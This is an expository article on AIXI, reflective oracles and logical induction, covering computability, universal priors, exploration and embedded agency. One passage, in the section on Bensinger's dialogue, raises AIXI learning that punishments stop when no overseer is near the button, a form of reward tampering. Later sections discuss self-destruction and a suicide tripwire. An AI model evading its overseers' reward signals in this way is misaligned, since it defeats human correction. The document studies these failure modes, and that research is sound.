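# AIXI, reflective oracles and logical induction: models of agents without limits on computation, and their use in AI alignment

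## What are these three models, and what does a reader need to know about computability?

AIXI, reflective oracles and logical induction are mathematical models of ideal reasoning that ignore, to different degrees, real computers' limits on time and memory. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a rule for acting well in an unknown world. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists its core assumptions: some computer program could generate the world, simpler worlds are more likely before any observations, and someone has fixed how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. Reflective oracles concern equally powerful reasoners who have to predict one another. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced them in *Reflective Oracles* (2015) to explain how such reasoners could exist in one world without contradiction. Logical induction is a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements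 that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues introduced it in *Logical Induction* (2016). Reflective oracles and logical induction came largely out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

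Someone playing a video game is outside the game. They act on it only by pressing buttons and observe it only through the screen, and nothing that happens in the game can rewire their brain. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call an agent in this position dualistic, meaning that it interacts with its environment only through fixed channels for actions and observations. A clever enough player could hold the entire game in mind and work out where each sequence of button presses would lead.

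A person deciding whether to have another coffee before planning the week is an embedded agent, meaning one that is part of the world it reasons about. The coffee will affect the brain that does the planning, which is itself a physical object. An embedded agent is smaller than its world and made of the same material. It cannot store an exact model of the whole world, because that model would have to include the agent and the model itself. It can also change itself, for better or worse, and the world may contain other agents very much like it.

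Demski and Garrabrant classify AIXI as dualistic, partly because of its fixed channels. Another reason is that AIXI is uncomputable but considers only computable environments, so it consists of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than anything it can think about. Explaining this precisely requires a little computability theory.

### Programs as sources of probability

Computer scientists model a program as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Suppose the machine can also flip fair coins. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, write λ_T(a | x) for the probability that program T, given the string x of symbols so far, halts and prints the symbol a. Multiplying these probabilities along a string gives the probability of the whole string:

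λ_T(x₁…x_n) = λ_T(x₁) · λ_T(x₂ | x₁) · … · λ_T(x_n | x₁…x_{n−1})

This is the program's output distribution. Its probabilities can add up to less than 1 because programs can get stuck. For example, suppose a program flips a coin and prints 1 on heads. On tails it flips again, then prints 0 on heads or loops forever on tails. It prints 1 with probability 1/2, 0 with probability 1/4, and nothing with probability 1/4. If the program is run again for a second symbol, the four two-symbol strings have a total probability of 9/16.

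An assignment that can leak in this way is called a semimeasure. Formally, it is a function ν on strings for which ν(x) is at least the sum of ν(xa) over all possible next symbols a. An ordinary probability measure is the special case in which these two quantities are always equal, so nothing leaks.

### The computability ladder

Some numbers are harder to get at than others, and the three models sit at different heights on the resulting ladder.

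The lowest level consists of the computable quantities, which a program can calculate to any precision chosen in advance. Most people don't know whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, but the question is computable because a known procedure will find the answer and stop.

A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can approach it from below, even if there is no way to compute how far away the program's current estimate is. An example is the probability that a given coin-flipping program ever halts. We can estimate it by running the program for k steps on every possible sequence of k flips and adding up the probabilities of the sequences on which it halts. As k grows, the total never falls, and it converges to the true probability. But there is no general way to tell how far the total still is from that probability, since a program that has run for a billion steps may halt on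 the next one.

A limit-computable quantity is one that a program can approximate by guesses that converge, with no guarantee that each guess improves on the last. One example is the chance that a program prints 1, given that it prints anything at all. This is a ratio of two lower semicomputable numbers. The approximations to both numbers never decrease, but their ratio may rise and fall before it converges. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, compare the approximating program to an "anytime algorithm", which can be stopped at any time to give its current answer. That answer will be close to correct if the program has run long enough, but one does not know whether it has. If a quantity is not limit-computable, an ordinary program cannot approximate it even in this way.

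### Solomonoff's universal mixture

Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s to predict a sequence by consulting every program at once. Each program p is a hypothesis about where the data come from. Its initial weight is 2 to the minus its length in bits, so a program one bit longer starts with half the weight. The universal mixture is the weighted sum

ξ(x) = Σ_p 2^(−ℓ(p)) · ν_p(x)

where ℓ(p) is the length of p and ν_p is its output distribution. (The coding scheme allows no program to be the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.) One can picture the same thing as a universal computer, a machine able to run any program, fed with coin flips in place of a program. The chance of flipping out one particular program of length ℓ is exactly 2^(−ℓ).

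Given the observed bits x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is ξ(x1)/ξ(x). Programs that predicted the data well gain weight relative to the others, as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose "fair coin" takes 5 bits to write and "always 1" takes 10. Then "fair coin" starts with 32 times the weight of "always 1". Each observed 1 halves that ratio, so the two have equal weight after five 1s, and after fifteen, "always 1" has 1,024 times the weight of "fair coin".

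The method's guarantee follows from a simple inequality. The mixture ξ is a sum of non-negative terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them, which means that ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−ℓ(p)) · ν_p(x) for every program p and every string x. A predictor's log loss is the sum of −log₂ of the probabilities it gave to the bits that occurred. Taking logarithms of the inequality shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds p's by at most ℓ(p) bits, on any data of any length. For a 100-bit program, the difference is at most 100 bits.

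### A program that does the opposite

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short proof that no computer could run a predictor this good. The proof adapts an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic.

1. Suppose that P is a computable predictor which learns every computable sequence of bits. After enough data, that is, it gives a probability close to 1 to each bit that comes next.
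2. Write a program D that contains a copy of P. At every step, D runs P on the bits that D has printed so far and reads off the probability of a 1.
3. If that probability is 1/2 or more, D prints 0. Otherwise D prints 1.
4. P is computable, so D is too, and P should in time learn D's output. Yet by construction P never gives more than 1/2 to the bit that arrives. P cannot exist.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* illustrates it with a map of a road that is still being built. The builders will see the map and deliberately lay the road differently, so even the best surveyor can't draw an accurate one.

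The argument does not rule out Solomonoff's mixture, because the mixture is not computable. The construction depends on including the leaky semimeasures. Kusum (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that no program can list all the computable probability measures. A program can, however, list all programs, including those that get stuck. The mixture over this larger class is lower semicomputable, so it belongs to the class.

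The predictions, however, are ratios, and they are one level higher in the hierarchy of computability. They are limit-computable, but no program can approach them from below. Sterkenburg shows this with a second diagonal construction. If a program could approach the mixture's predictions from below, another program could print 1s until it confirmed that the mixture gave more than 1/2 to another 1, then print a 0, and repeat this forever. The result would be a computable sequence in which the mixture gave more than 1/2 to a 1 before every 0.

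### Why a halting oracle does not settle it

A natural response is to allow a stronger machine, one that can query an oracle. An oracle is an imagined device that may answer questions no program can answer. The standard example is a halting oracle, which correctly determines whether any given ordinary program will ever stop. A machine with a halting oracle can compute every limit-computable quantity to any precision, including Solomonoff's predictions. Ordinary programs can no longer make its predictions fail, because they cannot run a copy of it.

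But if D has the same oracle, it can again run the predictor, look at the answer and print the other bit. To predict D, the predictor now has to consider programs that use a halting oracle, and a halting oracle cannot decide whether those programs halt. That takes a second, stronger oracle, which in turn cannot decide whether programs that use it halt, and so on without end. Kusum states the general result that, for any deterministic oracle, the programs that use it cannot compute the predictions of the best predictor for those programs.

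This matters whenever a world contains two reasoners of the same kind. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano use the game of Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs, each with the other's source code. If each could foresee the other's choice, no pair of choices would be stable, because whoever stood to lose would switch. If each tries to predict the other by simulating it, both run forever. Giving both players halting oracles does not help, because a halting oracle only covers ordinary programs, and each player would then face a program that has an oracle too.

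One could instead weaken the oracle by letting it answer at random when a program queries it about the program's own output. This is the idea of a reflective oracle. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, first consider an oracle without this randomness. It must correctly report the output of any program that halts, even one that queries the oracle, but may answer either way about a program that loops. No such oracle can exist, because a program can query it about its own output and return the opposite.

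### Realizability

Much of learning theory assumes realizability, which means that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses and has positive weight from the start. Under this assumption, a Bayesian predictor's forecasts converge to the true probabilities. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) stress in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that this result does not require assuming that the future will resemble the past.

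The log-loss bound still holds without realizability, because its proof does not assume that any hypothesis is true. But many other guarantees can fail. MIRI's list of possible failures includes beliefs that oscillate forever, probabilities that do not match frequencies, and arbitrarily bad estimates of simple averages.

According to MIRI, Solomonoff's method need not assume that the world is computable. One can read the mixture as competing with every computable predictor, in which case the assumption is about the competing predictors rather than the world. Sterkenburg examines the same reading and finds that if only computable methods count as possible methods, the universal mixture is not one of them. The reading preserves the bound on prediction error but doesn't do the same for AIXI, since MIRI also reports that the existing optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume realizability.

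The assumption that the hypothesis class contains the true world is hard to satisfy for an embedded agent. The true world contains the agent, and perhaps others equally powerful, so any hypothesis that describes the world exactly must also describe them. The diagonal argument shows how easily such a hypothesis can fall outside the class.

### How much computation is "infinite"?

The three models differ in computability, although writers often say that all of them assume infinite computing power. Leike and Hutter proved that exact AIXI is not even limit-computable, although a version whose actions are only nearly optimal is. Reflective oracles are not computable either, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that at least one is limit-computable.

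Researchers disagree about how much it helps for a method to be limit-computable. Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal of a perfect agent must be limit-computable to guide practical research. Sterkenburg doubts that limit-computable methods are really within reach. A forecaster has to commit to a number at some point. If a program decides when to stop refining the guess, the whole procedure is computable and the diagonal argument defeats it. Otherwise, the forecaster is relying on something uncomputable. This is a strong objection to trying to run the universal predictor. It has less force against using the predictor as a definition to prove theorems about, as most of the research does.

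Logical inductors are different because they are computable outright. Garrabrant and colleagues give an explicit algorithm that finishes each day's computation and outputs a finite table of probabilities. They still call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it uses its resources inefficiently and its good properties hold only in the long run. No one can compute in general how long that run is. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any level below certainty, such as 99 per cent, and state a day after which the inductor's probability must exceed that level if the sentence is provable. One could then find out whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the probability is still at or below any of these levels after the stated day. No program can decide provability for every sentence, so no program can state those days.

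## How does AIXI choose its actions, and how far is it from being computable?

AIXI combines Solomonoff's universal mixture with planning. The mixture gives a probability to everything that might follow each course of action, and AIXI takes the first action of the best course.

### Actions, percepts and discounting

At each time step t, the agent takes an action a_t, and the environment returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every history. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, assume that there are finitely many actions and percepts and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Beyond this, they assume only that the environment's probabilities are lower semicomputable. The environment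 may therefore react to something the agent did a million steps ago, and it may contain traps that the agent can never leave.

An agent that lives for ever could collect infinite reward under many different policies, and there would be no way to rank them. Each reward is therefore multiplied by a weight γ_k, called a discount, that depends on its time step k, and the weights have a finite sum. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, all the steps after the next 29 together carry less than 5 per cent of the total weight. The effective horizon is the stretch of time that carries nearly all the weight.

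### The formula

The universal mixture for an agent is a weighted sum over environments ν:

ξ(e₁…e_t ‖ a₁…a_t) = Σ_ν w_ν · ν(e₁…e_t ‖ a₁…a_t)

The mixture predicts what is to the left of the double bar and takes what is to the right as given. The actions are inputs, so AIXI assigns no probabilities to its own behaviour. The weights w_ν work as in Solomonoff's method.

For an agent that acts until step m, without discounting, AIXI's choice after a history h is

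a_t = arg max_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{e_{t+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_t + … + r_m) · ξ(e_t…e_m | h ‖ a_t…a_m)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last factor is the probability of one possible future, given the history and the actions, and the bracket is the total reward in that future. The innermost sum averages over the final percept. The maximum before it picks the best final action for each situation the agent might be in at step m. The next sum averages over the percept before that, and so on back to the present, where "arg max" returns the best action instead of its value.

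The formula sums over the percepts the environment might produce and maximizes over the actions the agent can take. The sums and maxima alternate because the agent sees each percept before it acts again. If all the maxima came first, the formula would choose a fixed list of actions, regardless of what the agent later observed. With discounting, each reward r_k is multiplied by its weight γ_k, and the final step m goes to infinity.

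Even with only two actions and two percepts, AIXI must consider about a trillion possible futures to plan 20 steps ahead, and no program can compute their probabilities exactly.

### A two-world example

Suppose AIXI considers only two worlds. World A has a 3-bit program and world B a 5-bit one, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 when rescaled to sum to 1. Action L gives a reward of 0.3 in both worlds. Action R gives a reward of 0 in A and 1 in B.

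With one step left, L is worth 0.3 and R is worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. AIXI takes L.

With two steps left, starting with L earns 0.3 but gives the agent no information about which world it is in, because the reward is the same in both. L is then the best choice again, and the total is 0.60. Starting with R reveals which world the agent is in. With probability 0.8 the reward is 0, so the agent is in A, switches to L and ends with 0.3. With probability 0.2 the reward is 1, so the agent is in B, repeats R and ends with 2. The expected total is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.64, so AIXI chooses R.

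R lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.1 on the first step and raises it by 0.14 on the second, because the agent then knows which world it is in when it chooses its action. AIXI has no separate rule for when to explore. *From AGI to ASI* points out that the formula implicitly settles the trade-off between exploring and collecting reward.

### Good predictions and poor actions

Solomonoff proved a bound on the mixture's total error when it passively predicts symbols from a computable source. The error at each step is the squared difference between the mixture's probability and the true probability, summed over every possible next symbol. If the source's shortest program has K bits, the expected total error over all time is at most about 0.35 × K. For a 100-bit source, the limit is 35 over an infinite future, so the errors must shrink towards zero.

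By a related theorem, as an agent follows a policy, the mixture's estimate of the reward that policy will earn converges to the true value. The theorem does not guarantee accurate estimates for actions the agent doesn't take.

In the two-world example, an agent can predict its rewards perfectly and still choose badly. If it cares only about the current step, it always takes L, because it expects a reward of 0.3 from L and 0.2 from the other action. It does receive 0.3 each time, as predicted, but if the true world is B, it could have earned 1 a step. It never discovers this because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, whereas a weather forecaster sees tomorrow's weather whatever the forecast was.

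A longer horizon fixes this example but not every example. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes a family of worlds in which action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2, while action 1 gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 assigns probability 1/2 to that step never coming and spreads the rest over all possible steps, with less weight on later ones. On a scale where the maximum is 1, trying action 1 at the start is worth at least 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the rewards will never begin rises to 102/103, and another try is worth at most about 0.455. The agent never tries again, even if the rewards would have begun at step 500.

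### In what sense is AIXI optimal?

AIXI is defined as the agent with the highest expected reward, averaged over all environments using the mixture's weights. This average is also the Legg–Hutter score, a proposed measure of intelligence, so AIXI gets the top score by definition. Its top score does not show how well it does in any one environment.

A more demanding standard is asymptotic optimality, which requires an agent to eventually act as well as possible in every environment in the class. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) distinguishes two versions. The strong version requires the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best achievable from its current position to go to zero. The weak version requires only the average of this gap over time to go to zero, so the agent may keep exploring forever at a falling rate. Hutter conjectured that AIXI met the weak version. Laurent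 Orseau refuted this in 2010 by proving that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior meets it in the class of all computable environments.

Orseau's result leaves open how badly AIXI can perform. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it can perform almost arbitrarily badly, depending on the programming language used to measure program length (formally, the choice of universal Turing machine). This choice hardly matters for prediction in the long run, because a translator of fixed length is enough to run programs written in one language in another.

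Leike and Hutter's main construction is the dogmatic prior. It starts with any computable policy π, such as "do nothing", and a small number ε. They define an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever after the first departure from π, an outcome they call hell. The dogmatic prior is a new mixture that gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2.

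While the agent follows π, the two components make identical predictions, so no evidence can change their relative weights. After rescaling, hell keeps a weight of 1/(1 + ε). An action that departs from π therefore has an expected value of at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. As long as the expected value of following π exceeds ε, following it is the only optimal choice. With ε = 0.01, AIXI would keep doing nothing as long as it expected this to earn more than 1 per cent of the maximum reward.

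Adding a third world to the two-world example shows the effect. In world C, L gives a reward of 0.3 as before, but taking R even once brings zero reward for ever. Let C have a weight of 0.9, which leaves 0.08 for A and 0.02 for B. Over a long life, starting with R now averages 0.08 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.044 a step, against 0.3 for L, so AIXI takes L. Because L gives 0.3 in all three worlds, the weights never change and AIXI keeps taking L for ever. A weight of about a third on C would be enough to cause this.

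Leike and Hutter give a case in which the agent earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI keep to a policy that gets one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing. This doesn't work on an agent that looks only one step ahead, because hell would begin too late to deter it.

Their other construction, the indifference prior, applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. It uses a language in which the first m bits of every program scramble the agent's first m actions. The percepts, when averaged over all programs, do not depend on what the agent does, so every policy is optimal. This language looks contrived, since it has no programs of m bits or fewer. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI, from acting at all.

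These constructions undermine the earlier claims of optimality:

- The Legg–Hutter score depends on the language too. An AIXI built with one language can score close to the minimum under another, and for any computable policy, including "do nothing", some language puts its score close to the maximum.
- Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has this property. Wherever a rival would act differently, some computable environment pays 1 for ever for the original policy's action and 0 for ever for the rival's.
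- Another theorem makes AIXI "self-optimising" in any class of environments where some policy can learn to do well everywhere. The class of all computable environments contains no such policy.

It is hard to say what makes a language bad, which weakens the reply that nobody would choose a dogmatic one and that the results only show that bad choices exist. Requiring a short translator from some standard language would not exclude dogmatic languages, because they can run ordinary programs with only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, or ten bits for ε = 1/1024. The same ten bits would add almost nothing to a predictor's total loss. A strict enough test in the other direction would rule out dogmatic languages built around complicated policies, but someone would still have to choose the standard language. Leike and Hutter also mention that Markus Müller tried to find a natural language by averaging over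 how easily languages simulate one another, but failed because no stable average exists. They conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory, dependent on the choice of the UTM", the universal Turing machine.

That conclusion seems right for the class of all computable environments, but it does not hold for every smaller class. In worlds with finitely many states where the agent can always get back to any state, Bayesian agents become strongly asymptotically optimal if their effective horizon grows without limit.

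### Adding exploration

If too little exploration is the problem, one can add more. Meulemans and colleagues recommend this remedy and give Thompson sampling as an example. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, analyse a version with three steps:

1. Draw one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current weights.
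2. Act for one effective horizon as though that environment were certainly the true one.
3. Update the weights and draw again.

AIXI averages over its hypotheses before acting, so a hell hypothesis with a large weight can outweigh all the others. An agent that uses Thompson sampling instead draws one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its weight, and acts as if it were true. With the weights 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02 from the example, the agent draws world B about once in 50 draws and then tries R. If it is in B, it finds the reward of 1 that AIXI would never find.

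More generally, the weight of the true environment never falls to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it. The agent also tests hypotheses that wrongly predict something better and finds that they are false. Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value goes to zero in every environment in the class, whatever the prior, a guarantee called asymptotic optimality in mean.

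Their version does not meet the strong standard, because it commits to each draw for a whole horizon and occasionally follows a bad one. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent, Inq, that meets the standard under geometric discounting. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. The total to be learned is finite, so its probability of exploring approaches zero.

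Any deterministic policy, AIXI included, can keep falling short by nearly a quarter of the maximum value. This follows from a theorem of Lattimore and Hutter cited in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, predicts the total reward that will follow each action instead of modelling the environment. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but acts at random at a fixed rate. With suitable settings, its shortfall eventually stays below any chosen ε. The proof requires AIQI's hypotheses to include the true distribution of rewards under its own policy, a form of realizability that refers to the agent itself.

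This exploration can do permanent harm. In world C, the Thompson sampler will also eventually draw B, take R and earn nothing from then on. It is still optimal by the theorem's definition, which compares the agent with the best policy from its current position, because every policy earns nothing once the agent is in the trap.

Cohen and colleagues proved that if the true environment never offers near-maximal reward for ever, then a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either bring about any given event or lose the ability to do so. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. The proof relies on the size of the class of environments. For any action the agent has tried n times, some computable environment matches everything seen so far but gives maximum reward for ever after try n + 1. An agent that must do well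 in every environment can't ignore that possibility, so it keeps trying everything.

Exploration can lose a lot of reward even without traps. Leike and colleagues describe a choice among many options, where one is known to be almost perfect and another is perfect, but the agent doesn't know which. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates for the perfect option, and the known option falls 1 per cent short of it. Settling for the known option loses 10 units of reward over 1,000 steps. Thompson sampling loses about 500, because it tries half the candidates on average. Leike and colleagues also show that average losses vanish in the long run if the environment allows recovery from mistakes and the discounting meets mild conditions.

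So AIXI's reluctance to explore can seem sensible, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. They propose a different agent, Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor, and whether this is safe depends on the mentor. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and stops asking for help.

### Where AIXI sits on the computability ladder

AIXI's use of the universal mixture in place of a known environment is a bigger obstacle to computing it than planning is. If the agent knew the true environment, and the probabilities of the next percept were computable and always summed to one, a program could find a policy within any chosen ε of the best by searching the tree of futures only as far as the effective horizon.

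AIXI is incomputable partly because it relies on conditional probabilities. Its formula uses the probability of future percepts given the history, which, like Solomonoff's predictions, is a ratio of two lower semicomputable numbers. Leike and Hutter show that the value of each action is therefore limit-computable.

Ties also make AIXI harder to compute. If two actions differ in value, a program's choice settles once its estimates are accurate enough to keep the better action ahead. But if the values are exactly equal, the estimates may keep swapping places, so the choice may never settle. Either action would do, but a program that aims for exact optimality has to determine whether there is a tie. This puts exact AIXI at most one level above limit-computable, in a class that logicians call Δ⁰₃. The class consists of problems for which a machine with a halting oracle could produce converging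 guesses.

An agent that only has to be approximately optimal avoids this problem. For any ε above zero, there is a limit-computable policy whose value is within ε of AIXI's. A program can keep its current choice until another action's estimated value is higher by some fixed margin, and since the estimates converge, it will switch only finitely often. Leike and Hutter get the same effect by rounding values to a grid.

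No version of exact AIXI is computable, whatever programming language is used to define it. If one were, a computable environment could run a copy of it, give reward 0 as long as the agent acted as the copy does, and give reward 1 forever after the first deviation. As AIXI followed its own policy there and received no reward, its estimate of that policy's value would fall below the weight it gives to this environment. Deviating would be worth at least that weight, so AIXI would deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

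It is less clear whether exact AIXI is limit-computable. Leike and Hutter state in their paper's abstract that it is not, but their theorems prove this only for the optimal policy in one specially built environment, and for AIXI itself under an older definition of value and a particular programming language. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, say more cautiously that AIXI "may be as hard as" Δ⁰₃.

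The two definitions of value differ in how they treat the probability lost when a program stops producing percepts. The older, iterative definition counts only the rewards in histories that go on for ever. Suppose that one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives 0.01 and the world continues without further reward. The second action has the higher value under the iterative definition. The recursive definition, which Leike and Hutter favour, counts each reward when it arrives, so the first action has the higher value. The recursive 
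value is also lower in the arithmetical hierarchy, because with non-negative rewards the computed total can only grow as the calculation looks further ahead.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows a computable environment that never leaks | limit-computable | computable |
| AIXI, recursive value | at most one level above limit-computable | limit-computable |
| AIXI, iterative value | at most two levels above limit-computable | at most one level above limit-computable |

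One can read the leaked probability as a chance of death, after which the agent earns nothing. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that this probability tends to match any real chance of death. They suggest treating it as complete ignorance about what comes next, and prove that for ordinary discounted rewards this reading recovers the recursive definition.

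Agents with added exploration face similar limits. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* proves that no asymptotically optimal agent can be computable, but Leike and Hutter construct a limit-computable agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal. They start from Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which switches from AIXI's policy to pure information-gathering whenever it expects to learn enough. They then replace both of its exact policies with approximate ones.

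## What goes wrong when AIXI is part of the world it models?

AIXI's formula places the agent outside the world it models. Any machine that ran something like AIXI would be inside that world, with a power cable that someone could unplug. Critics have raised three objections to this mismatch. People often conflate them, but fixing one can leave the other two unresolved.

### Three complaints

The best-known failure is the anvil problem. In a March 2008 blog comment, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, predicted that AIXI and its computable variant AIXItl would eventually smash themselves with an anvil "just to see what happens". Fox's *Anvil Problem* traces the fault to AIXI's definition. The formula for an action's value assumes that the agent will pick the best available action at every later step, even if the action being valued is to smash the computer that does the picking. AIXI's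 hypotheses are only about percepts, so none of them can contradict this assumption.

Another complaint concerns computability. AIXI considers only lower semicomputable environments, but the best known computability result for AIXI itself, even with slightly suboptimal actions, is one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy. Meulemans and colleagues give the case of a world that contains a second agent running AIXI. That world is not lower semicomputable, so the first agent's hypotheses don't include it and realizability fails. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) points out that computable versions have the same problem. AIXItl considers programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per decision, but it needs roughly t · 2^l steps itself. With l = 20, that is about a million times the limit, so AIXItl is not among the programs it considers.

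The remaining objection is that AIXI has no hypothesis in which its actions come from a physical process. Each program in its mixture takes actions as inputs and returns percepts. Such a program may describe a computer in the corner of the room in detail, but it must still accept any action from outside, including one the computer would never have produced. Bensinger argues that AIXI lacks "bridge hypotheses", beliefs about how its own computations correspond to things in the world. Stronger hypotheses would let AIXI model a world that contains a second AIXI, but they would not supply bridge hypotheses.

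### Could AIXI learn to leave the anvil alone?

No theorem shows that AIXI would drop an anvil on its own hardware, as Yudkowsky predicted. His prediction fits agents that never stop exploring, which Cohen and colleagues proved tend to end up destroyed or incapacitated. AIXI has a different known weakness: it may stop exploring too early. A more modest criticism is that nothing in AIXI's definition gives it a reason to protect its hardware.

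AIXI's defenders answer that experience can give it a reason to avoid damage. Its hypotheses cannot represent damage as changing its choices, but they can represent damage as changing the effects of those choices. Suppose that when engineers hold a magnet to one of the robot's fuses, the right arm slows down and the reward drops. An ordinary program can describe this pattern, and AIXI will find it. After enough episodes of this kind, AIXI would accurately predict how much each injury reduces its reward. It would still wrongly expect to exist after being destroyed, but that error would not affect its decision. An agent that expects its actions to do nothing and its rewards to be zero forever puts the same value on the anvil as an agent that expects to stop existing.

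Bensinger wrote his essay as a dialogue between himself and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI, and much of it is about this reply. Xia proposes that human trainers lower the reward whenever AIXI lifts an anvil or approaches a cliff. Bensinger has several objections:

- A robot that rescues mountaineers has to work at the edge of cliffs, where a single wrong movement destroys it without warning.
- The trainers can punish only the dangers they notice, so AIXI learns to predict the trainers instead of the dangers.
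- Small, passing punishments do not rule out a large reward at the bottom of the cliff, and an agent that values information might jump to find out.
- AIXI may work out that the punishments stop when nobody is near the button, which is one form of the wider problem of agents tampering with their rewards.

Xia answers that Solomonoff's method generalises extremely well, and that an agent which has met eight deadly things will recognise the ninth.

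Most of these objections apply to any agent that learns from rewards in a world with irreversible mistakes. One reader commented under *The Problem with AIXI* that children would make the same kind of mistake if their parents did not watch them. Bensinger's better argument is that people can learn from what happens to others. A person who sees someone else die or take a drug can draw conclusions about their own case, because they think of themselves as the same kind of thing. AIXI can predict what an anvil does to another machine, but it has no hypothesis that puts it in the same class as that machine. Another reader suggested connecting several AIXItl machines so that each can read the others' percepts, then dropping an anvil on one so that the rest see its percepts turn to garbage. The survivors might then favour a simple program that treats all the percept streams alike, including their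 own. That correlation may be enough to keep them away from anvils, although they would have learned nothing about what they are.

Fox's page also records a proposal to fix the problem by redefining what AIXI does after a history containing actions it would not have chosen. In the usual definition, AIXI accepts its record of past actions as given. If electrodes in its circuits force a bad action, it carries on as though a friend had briefly taken over the game controller. The modified agent ignores the record and works out from its percepts alone what it would have done at each step. If it then sees that its arm did something else, it has evidence that interfering with its hardware changes the effect of its choices. It could then easily come to expect that an anvil would change that effect permanently.

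Training with rewards deals with damage better than with improvement. Trainers could reward AIXI for upgrading its processor, and it would learn which upgrades they like. But it could not recognize that a better processor would lead to better decisions, because its formula already assumes that all its future decisions will be perfect.

AIXI's critics and defenders disagree less than one might think from the anvil example. In the discussion under *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, a defender objects to the claim that Solomonoff's updating rule cannot learn facts of this sort, and the critic replies that he is not claiming this. His concern is that creating general AI is not just a matter of "building better and better approximations of AIXI", and the defender does not dispute this.

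### Missing probability as death

AIXI can, in a sense, represent its own death. Its mixture includes programs that get stuck and stop producing percepts, so the probabilities it assigns to the possible next percepts can sum to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If the probabilities after some action sum to 0.9, the agent assigns a probability of 0.1 to receiving no percept, in which case it never acts again.

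Martin and colleagues prove that treating missing probability as the chance of death is equivalent to modelling death as a state that the agent can never leave and that always gives zero reward. If we add this state to any environment with missing probability, and set the chance of entering it at each step to the missing probability, every policy keeps exactly the same value. AIXI therefore acts as though death gives zero reward, although nobody chose that reward.

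Adding the same constant to every reward normally changes no decisions, but here the reward for death stays at zero while the others change. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.4 at every step and another action is certain to kill the agent. The agent chooses the safe action, since 0.4 a step is better than 0. After 1 is subtracted from every reward, the safe action gives −0.6 a step and death still gives 0, so the agent kills itself at the first opportunity. Martin and colleagues prove both results for an agent that knows its environment. They suggest that negative rewards might serve as a tripwire, because a suicidal agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself without limit. They also concede that such an agent would itself be a safety risk.

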